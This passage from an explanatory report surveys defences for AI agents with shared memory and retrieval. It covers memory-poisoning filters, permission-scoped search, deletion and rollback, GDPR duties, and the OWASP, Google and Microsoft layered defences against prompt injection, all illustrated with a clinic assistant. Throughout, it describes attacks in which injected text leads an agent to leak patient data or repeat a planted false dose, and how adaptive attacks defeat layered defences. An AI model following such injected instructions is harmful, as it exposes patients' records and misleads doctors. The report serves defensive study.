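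Without a defence, stored attacks changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. The strictest policy reduced the share of attacks stored from about 98% to an average of 15% on three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the checklist, still stored 77%. With the retrieval screen as well, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on those three models and 20% on Llama.

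In tests with the memory system A-Mem, the policies lowered a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones by only 0.04 at most, except with Llama, where they also blocked many legitimate memories. But the test covered one simulated working week that the researchers wrote themselves. They also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and tested no attacker who knew about the defence. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that did well against fixed attacks, so the 12% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker.

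### Comparing memories with one another

In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that checking records one at a time can't be enough, because some are harmful only in certain situations. For example, "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice for ordinary emails but harmful when a phishing email arrives. They cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories.

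A-MemGuard compares records when the agent retrieves them. The model reasons about the user's request several times, each time using a different record. Software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far the chain departs from the others, and discards the record if the score passes a threshold. The rejected chain goes into a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one, so that it is less likely to copy an earlier mistake.

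Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success rates by over 95%, and by over 97% in tests with the health-record agent EHRAgent. The reduction was smaller, at over 60%, for indirect attacks, in which the agent's own errors reinforce one another. On ordinary tasks, A-MemGuard was also the most accurate of the defences they compared. It needs more computation as the number of records grows, because each record needs its own line of reasoning.

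The method assumes that most retrieved records are accurate. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with false records until they form the consensus. The version of A-MemGuard adapted for the benchmark *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when only one record is retrieved, because there is nothing to compare it with. Torres and colleagues add that memories of plain facts contain no reasoning to compare, so a false laboratory address might go undetected.

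Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* checks the records' metadata as well as their content for signs of coordinated attacks. If one new account added 30 records about the same drug within an hour, for example, the timing would be suspicious even if every sentence looked normal. This should help against flooding, but probably not against one well-placed false record.

### Searching only what the user may read

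These checks are meant to keep out false records. The simplest way to keep true records from the wrong people is to give each user a separate store. A shared store can give much the same protection by checking permissions before searching for similar records. *AIM* (2026) does this in the search index itself, so a search can't reach another user's private memories.

Some systems search everyone's records and filter the results afterwards. For a query q from user p and a memory M, the two methods are

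$$\text{top-}k\big(q, \{m \in M : p \in \text{scope}(m)\}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \{m \in \text{top-}k(q, M) : p \in \text{scope}(m)\}$$

where scope(m) is the set of people who may read record m. Suppose a nurse may read 20 of the clinics' 200 records, and the retriever returns four. If the four closest matches belong to other clinics, filtering afterwards leaves her with nothing, even if her own record came fifth. Checking permissions first would have returned it. An empty result may also reveal that someone else has records on the subject. And other people's text has already left the store by the time the filter runs, so it may end up in a log or cache.

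*Cross-agent memory sharing*, in the documentation of the database company Neo4j, similarly warns that filtering a limited page of results can miss relevant ones and "does not create an access-control boundary". It adds that not every memory function enforces the user's identity, and that one search function accepts a session identifier but doesn't use it to limit the search. A developer who assumed otherwise could expose one user's records to another.

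Filtering afterwards can still prevent a leak, as it did in the MemLeak experiments, but it is weaker as the main barrier because developers have to add it to every route by which a record can reach the model.

### The case for shared memory

Separate stores also stop people from benefiting from each other's experience. When Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA, they found the biggest difference on tasks that only other users had tried, using other agents. On those tasks, private memory raised the pass rate by 1.6 percentage points over no memory, while the best version of MIXUA raised it by 13.9. On tasks that nobody had tried, MIXUA raised it by 10.1 points and a single global memory raised it by 5.5.

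MIXUA splits each session into reusable and protected material and gives them to separate writers, so the writer of shared records never receives the protected part. This made the system expensive. The best version cost about 11 times as much per task as having no memory, although a cheaper one kept most of the gain at about four times the no-memory cost.

Permissions also change when people join, leave or switch roles. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a private and a shared tier, with a permanent note on every record of its contributor, the time, and the agents and resources involved. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may use record m only if

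$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

The user must therefore have access to every agent that helped create the record, and the agent now serving the user must have access to every resource used to create it. If each clinic had its own assistant, an assistant could retrieve a note based on one clinic's patient database only if it had access to that database. If the clinic later withdrew that access, the assistant's next search would not return the note.

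This rule doesn't check who contributed the record. A patient's name typed by a doctor is protected only if the writing policy removes it or puts the record in the private tier. Even a useful lesson can reveal too much. In an example from Bhattarai and Vu, a research group's agent saves one member's preferred laboratory methods in a shared playbook, and a colleague could learn about unpublished work from them.

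*GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories on 91 long episodes involving several people, and found consistent trade-offs between usefulness, access control and forgetting. A reasonable compromise for the clinics would be to share lessons about the software and keep anything about patients separate, though they would lose some useful medical experience.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a way to learn from pooled records while limiting what an answer reveals about any one of them. Let D and D′ be two collections that differ by one record. A randomised system A is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S,

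$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means that adding or removing a record hardly changes the probability of any answer, and δ allows for a small chance of a larger change. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, an answer that has a 10% probability without a patient's record has at most about an 11% probability with it.

To make retrieval differentially private, the system can divide the records into fixed groups, have the model answer from each group, and add random noise to the vote counts before choosing the answer with the most votes. If 40 groups support an answer, noise of a few votes rarely matters, but it can easily hide an answer that only one group supports. The assistant could learn how clinics usually handle a problem, but couldn't reliably recall one patient's allergy. Ordinary top-k retrieval exists largely to find such specific records, so differential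 privacy can't replace it.

The guarantee also weakens with use. If the system chooses each of 100 words with ε = 0.1, the simplest bound on the total ε is 10, which is a very weak guarantee because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Better accounting methods give lower totals, but answering many long questions still requires more noise or a weaker guarantee. The ε value applies to a single record, so if a patient appears in 12 records, the bound for that patient is 12 times as high.

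### Deleting a record and what came from it

Deleting a stored conversation may leave its contents in a summary, a search index, a copy shared with another user or a procedure the agent learned from it. Lin and colleagues cite Shang and colleagues, who studied agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

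To find these derivatives, the system has to record what each memory came from. LinEra, another design in the survey, treats a memory as derived from everything its writer could see when writing it. It encrypts the records. Deleting a source makes the contents of all its recorded descendants unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and the current keys.

This can destroy a lot of useful memory. In a test on ten long conversations, the researchers deleted 1% of the turns (single messages) and measured how well the remaining memories could answer questions:

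| What the writer read at once | Derived memories erased | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

If 1% of turns are deleted at random, the chance that a four-turn passage contains a deleted turn is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, which is close to the measured result. How much a deletion loses therefore depends partly on how much text developers choose to summarise at once. The system was scored before it had rebuilt any memories from the remaining text, so some of the loss may be temporary.

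After a poisoning attack, an operator may want to restore the memory to an earlier state. ChronoMem does this with snapshots of the whole memory, but it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. A snapshot may also contain records that a patient has since asked the clinics to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

where L is the memory available to the agent, t₀ is the earlier time, and $P_t$ applies today's deletions and permissions. Restoring a snapshot also loses legitimate records added since. A more selective method traces which memories affected which actions and repeats only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and reduced costs in tests, but some faults recurred.

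A failed search is weak evidence that information is gone from memory. MemCut, a benchmark from October 2026, therefore also gives a model the surviving related records directly and checks whether it can recover the deleted information. AfterDeleteBench, from the same month, compares an agent that saw and then deleted some information with one that never saw it, which helps distinguish remembering from guessing. It also tests whether deleted information returns to memory.

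Even a good test can only put an upper bound on the likely risk. If 300 test questions reveal no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to questions similar to those tested.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases. These include when the data is no longer needed for its purpose, and when the person withdraws their consent and there is no other legal basis for processing the data. The organisation responsible normally has one month to tell the person what it has done. Under Article 19, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

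The right has exceptions, for example where another law requires the organisation to keep the data. The clinics may have to keep a patient's medical record for years, but that duty doesn't necessarily justify keeping another copy in an assistant's memory. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a summary about a patient can count as personal data even after the original conversation has been deleted. Data in which placeholders replace names is still personal data for the clinics, because they can link the placeholders to patients.

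Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore access to data after an incident, and regular testing of the safeguards. The law doesn't specifically require a separate store for each user or differential privacy. An operator has to be able to both restore and erase data, so deletions need to apply to restored backups too.

### Five requirements for a memory system

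In the November 2026 revision of their survey, Lin and colleagues set out Verifiable Memory Governance, a set of five requirements for a memory system. The last column gives related evidence because nobody has yet tested all five together on one system.

| Requirement | What the system must ensure | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every record has an authenticated source with permission to write it | Researchers have tested related filters such as AM-Sentry, mostly against fixed attacks |
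| Visible provenance | An auditor can trace a record back through every summary and merger | Some designs have formal checks or proofs; the measure of traceability is only proposed |
| Retrieval scoped to the person | A search returns only records that the person may read now | MemLeak tested ownership checks with simulated users |
| Rollback | A restored memory respects current deletions and permissions | ChronoMem tested snapshots; the test that includes later deletions is only proposed |
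| Verified forgetting | The chance of recovering deleted information stays below a set limit | MemCut and AfterDeleteBench tested controlled or artificial text |

Seven of the eight authors list an affiliation with MemTensor, a company that develops memory software, and the survey discloses that some of them also worked on MemOS and MemPrivacy. In comparing published descriptions, the authors credit MemOS with provenance records, snapshots and rollback, but note that the paper on its rival Mem0 specifies no dedicated method for authorising writes or rolling back. The authors have a commercial interest in a standard that favours such features, though this doesn't make their requirements wrong, and they acknowledge that MemOS still needs testing against them.

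A system could do well on most of these requirements by remembering almost nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore also test usefulness. The agent must reach a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory, and that minimum must be higher than the same agent's score with its memory switched off.

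## How the layers are combined and what they achieve together

No single defence covers every threat. Separate memories for each user don't prevent a supplier from planting a false guideline, and a rule against emailing outsiders doesn't prevent the assistant from repeating the false dose to a doctor. OWASP, Google and Microsoft therefore recommend several layers, in the hope that one will stop what another misses. How well this works depends on which threats each layer covers and whether the layers fail on the same inputs.

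### OWASP's lists

Many developers start from OWASP's ranked lists of security risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says it is unclear whether foolproof prevention exists, so it offers ways to reduce the harm, starting with a system prompt that states the model's role and limits.

For retrieval, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* advises developers to enforce permissions in the index itself, separate different groups' data, accept documents only from verified sources and keep unalterable logs of what the software retrieves. It also warns of embedding inversion, in which someone obtains the stored embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) and reconstructs much of the original text. The clinics would therefore have to protect the embeddings as carefully as the patient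 notes.

In December 2025 OWASP added a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates most of the list's entries with real incidents, including EchoLeak for goal hijacking and an attack on Gemini's memory for memory and context poisoning. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells agent security, recommends defending against such poisoning with checks on what the agent saves, separate memories for users and customers, provenance scores, gradual expiry of unverified entries, and human review of risky recalls.

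The agent list also covers exploiting people's trust, where a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. Human approval is one of the usual layers, so an attacker who controls the agent's wording may be able to defeat it too.

OWASP revised its top-ten list of language-model risks in August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first, and excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) rose from sixth to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it. OWASP's main advice applies either way: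 developers should assume that the model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can then do.

### Google's and Microsoft's layers

In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Google describes training Gemini 2.5 on attacks and building classifiers to discard emails and files that contain malicious instructions. Software also surrounds the remaining text with reminders to stick to the user's task, removes some images and links from the answer, and asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting calendar events. When a defence blocks something, Gemini tells the user.

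By April 2026, Gavish writes, a central policy engine also controlled which tools Gemini could use in sequence. When Google learns of a new attack, it can change these rules faster than it can retrain its classifiers. It tests a new defence by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the defence. This is a good way to measure what one layer adds to the others, but Gavish gives no results.

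Microsoft (2025) uses both probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence, such as spotlighting or the Prompt Shields detector, makes an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. For example, an organisation can label a file so that Copilot can't summarise it. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but it also needs probabilistic ones because nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injected instructions.

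Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* adds measures for agents that take many steps. Software can check whether the agent has drifted from its task, block risky sequences of tool calls, and withdraw each permission after use. Microsoft acknowledges that these layers add delay and complexity, and sometimes block legitimate actions. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) extends the approach to memory, with protections when memories are stored and retrieved, around the model, and in the user's controls.

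Neither Google's 2025 post nor Microsoft's gives a success rate for attacks against all the layers together. Microsoft did run a public contest in which over 800 people tried to get past prompt injection defences. It released more than 370,000 of their prompts, which other developers can use to test their own layers.

### Checking the output

A final layer checks the answer before the user sees it. The simplest version looks only for ways data could leak. Gemini doesn't display images from external URLs, so Google considers EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images inapplicable to Gemini. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service identifies as unsafe. The image rule works regardless of who wrote the text, but the link check depends on recognising bad URLs, so a new one could presumably get through.

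Other checks examine the answer's content. Software can search an answer for stored records, but exact matching misses paraphrases, as Huang and colleagues found when they read leaked outputs by hand. A second model can check whether the answer fits the question. It would probably flag a list of patients given in reply to a question about opening hours, but not a wrong dose given in reply to a question about doses.

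An assistant can do harm before it produces an answer, for example by sending an email or saving a false memory, so the operator needs to check tool calls and memory writes as well as the answer.

### Three layers measured together

In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) added three layers of defense one at a time and measured the effect of each addition across seven models. They wrote 847 attacks, based on 200 templates, to place in retrieved documents. Some were plain commands, while others were meant to extract data or to keep affecting the model over several rounds of retrieval.

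The first layer was a filter that compared each passage's embedding with those of harmless passages R and known attacks A:

$$\text{score}(p) = \alpha\, d(p, R) - \beta\, d(p, A)$$

Here d is the distance to the nearest member of the set, and α and β are weights. If both weights are 1, a passage at a distance of 0.6 from the nearest harmless text and 0.1 from the nearest attack scores 0.5. The filter flags the passage if its score exceeds a threshold. It also looks for words that suggest an attack.

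The next layer, called guardrails, changed the prompt to mark where each document began and ended and to warn the model that documents might contain malicious instructions. The last layer, response verification, checked whether an answer's length, tone and content suited the question, and used a small trained model to look for signs of an attack.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless passages flagged | Task performance kept |
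|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and guardrails | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| All three | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The filter left 56% of the successful attacks, the guardrails left 57% of those, and response verification left 37% of the remainder:

$$0.560 \times 0.571 \times 0.372 \approx 0.119$$

Together, the layers prevented about 88% of the attacks that had worked without any defence. Each layer's share depends on the order in which the layers are added, because a later layer can stop only the attacks that earlier ones missed.

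The checks appear to have little effect on speed or performance. They added about 2% to GPT-4's response time, and task performance fell by less than 6%. But the performance tests included general multiple-choice exams, which don't show whether an agent can still search records or book appointments. The fall in false alarms is also odd. Ramakrishnan and Balaji say that response verification can recover passages that the filter wrongly flagged, but this doesn't explain why the guardrails, which only change the prompt, had a similar effect.

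A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance, as Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge, and the models dated from around 2023. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to several similar defences and beat them over 90% of the time. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. The 8.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker could succeed.

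*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) also added safeguards in phases, on a much smaller scale. Attacks that imitated the agent's internal question-and-answer format sometimes succeeded against the model alone, but an external filter blocked them. One system-level injection, however, succeeded in one of five runs in every phase. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with none of the safeguards addressing what made that injection work.

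### When the layers miss the same attacks

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Without assuming independence, the formula is

$$\Pr[M_1, M_2, M_3] = \Pr[M_1] \times \Pr[M_2 \mid M_1] \times \Pr[M_3 \mid M_1, M_2]$$

where $M_i$ means that layer i misses the attack. If the same attacks defeat every layer, both conditional probabilities are 1 and 10% get through. Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed with independent failures and 1,000 with identical ones, although each layer gets the same score when tested alone.

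Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 5% of attacks contain no suspicious wording and pass every layer, and each layer independently misses 5.3% of the others. Each layer still misses about 10% in total, but the share that passes all three is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

This is about 5%, or 50 times the figure for independent failures.

Layers that judge wording are likely to miss the same attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) mentions LlamaFirewall, an open-source tool that puts several classifiers around an agent. A polite email that contains no command might get past all of them.

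Ramakrishnan and Balaji's results also show signs of overlap. They report that guardrails reduced both attempts to override the agent's instructions and subtler text that changes how the model interprets its role by 62% to 67%. If this is the effect of guardrails alone, as seems likely, and the filter and guardrails failed independently, 14% to 17% of the override attempts would have succeeded against both. The measured rate was 25.1%. For the subtler attacks, the expected rate was 13% to 15%, and the measured rate was 19.4%.

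A 10% miss rate is measured on a sample of attacks, but an attacker who adapts will look for an attack that every layer misses. They can revise one message until it gets through, as the discoverers of EchoLeak did.

False alarms can also add up. If each of three layers independently blocks 2% of harmless passages, and one alarm is enough to block a passage, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of harmless passages. Adding another detector that makes the same mistakes as the existing ones might block more of the doctors' work without stopping many more attacks.

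Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. A detector relies on a message's wording, while a permission check relies on who is making the request, so rewording the message to evade the detector does not change the result of the permission check.

### Which layers affect which threats

Tests of individual defences suggest that the layers affect the main threats roughly as follows. A layer "stops" a threat only if labels and permissions are correct and the software checks every route. Retrieval checks include permissions and voting between passages, and storage controls include limits on who can add to the document index.

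| Threat | Model training | Screening | Retrieval checks | Action limits | Storage controls | Output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected order to send data through a tool | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Stops | Untouched | Untouched |
| Injected order to hide data in an image address | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Stops |
| Planted document with a false answer | Untouched | Reduces slightly | Reduces | Untouched | Reduces | Untouched |
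| Outdated or irrelevant document | May reduce | Untouched | May reduce | Untouched | Reduces | Untouched |
| False fact saved in memory | Reduces | Reduces slightly | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched |
| User extracting other people's records | Reduces | Reduces | Stops | Untouched | Stops | Reduces |
| Another person's record retrieved by accident | Reduces | Untouched | Stops | Untouched | Stops | Reduces |

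Action limits do not block the image route because designs like FIDES normally treat an answer to the user as harmless. They only partly reduce the harm from a false memory because they can block a payment or an email but not a misleading answer.

### Three cases at the clinics

Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to list earlier queries about HIV. TechInformed's *Microsoft publishes prompt abuse playbook for enterprise AI* describes a matching category of prompt abuse, in which a user writes prompts to extract the contents of sensitive files or datasets. A well-trained model may refuse and a detector may recognise the request, but she can keep rewording it. A permission check before the search blocks the request however she words it.

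An output check is still a useful backup because the permission check could contain a programming mistake, like the one that made the memory service skip its trust check when an agent requested a record by its identifier. An output check that searches answers for the names of other clinics' patients is unlikely to fail for the same reason, so these two layers come closer to the 0.1% case than two detectors would.

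The planted guideline is harder to stop. A supplier adds a document with a false dose, and a doctor asks about that drug. Screening and action limits do little, because there is no instruction to detect and no forbidden action to block. Voting helps only if enough of the other passages give the right dose. An output check that compares the answer with its sources would approve the false dose, because it matches the planted guideline.

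Even with all six layers in place, most could therefore give the assistant little protection, and the clinics depend mainly on controlling who can add documents. OWASP's advice to accept data only from verified sources would keep out strangers, but the supplier may be a verified source. A pharmacist would also need to review any dose change before it enters the index.

The last case involves no attack. A doctor asks about a drug for her patient, and the retriever returns a colleague's note about another patient with the same condition. A permission check before the search keeps the note out if the colleague works at a different clinic, but if they work at the same clinic, the doctor may be allowed to read it, so the check lets it through. The assistant might then answer as if her patient had the other patient's kidney function.

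To prevent this, the clinics could attach a patient number to every note and have ordinary code exclude notes about other patients. This filter would be reliable, but the assistant could no longer draw on how colleagues had treated similar patients, even though that is one reason to pool the memory.

### Whether making attacks costly is enough

Google defends its layers partly on grounds of cost. They make an attack harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. An attacker who cares only about money will keep trying while

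$$p \times V > c$$

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a set of patient records is worth $500, an email costs one cent to send, and one email in 1,000 gets past every layer. The expected gain is 50 cents per email, or 50 times the cost. The success rate would have to fall below one in 50,000 before the attack stopped paying.

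Layers also make an attack harder to design. The extra work may deter someone interested in one clinic, but an attacker can reuse the same attack against every organisation that uses the same product. The deterrent is strongest against crude attacks, such as most of those Google found on the open web, and for tasks where a successful attack gains little.

Others argue that some actions require defences with no real chance of failure. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that defensive system prompts and hand-written allowlists "fail silently", so an operator who sees no alarms can't tell whether the system is safe or an attacker has got through. The post offers FIDES's labels as an alternative for developers using Microsoft's Agent Framework. In an OWASP announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, founder of its language-model list, similarly calls for "enforceable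 controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

For actions like emailing patient records, the stricter view seems right. Nobody can recall the records afterwards, and a low average failure rate offers little protection if the attacker can choose the message. The clinics need software that blocks such an email, or at least a person who approves it after seeing the recipient and the contents. For summarising a newsletter, probabilistic layers are probably good enough, and the work lost to a design like CaMeL or FIDES could outweigh its benefits.

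But the stakes can be high even when an assistant takes no action. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) separates assistants that only read and produce text from agents that act. Software can most easily restrict the agents' actions. Those restrictions don't catch a wrong dose in an assistant's text, so a doctor still has to check the guideline it cites before she prescribes.
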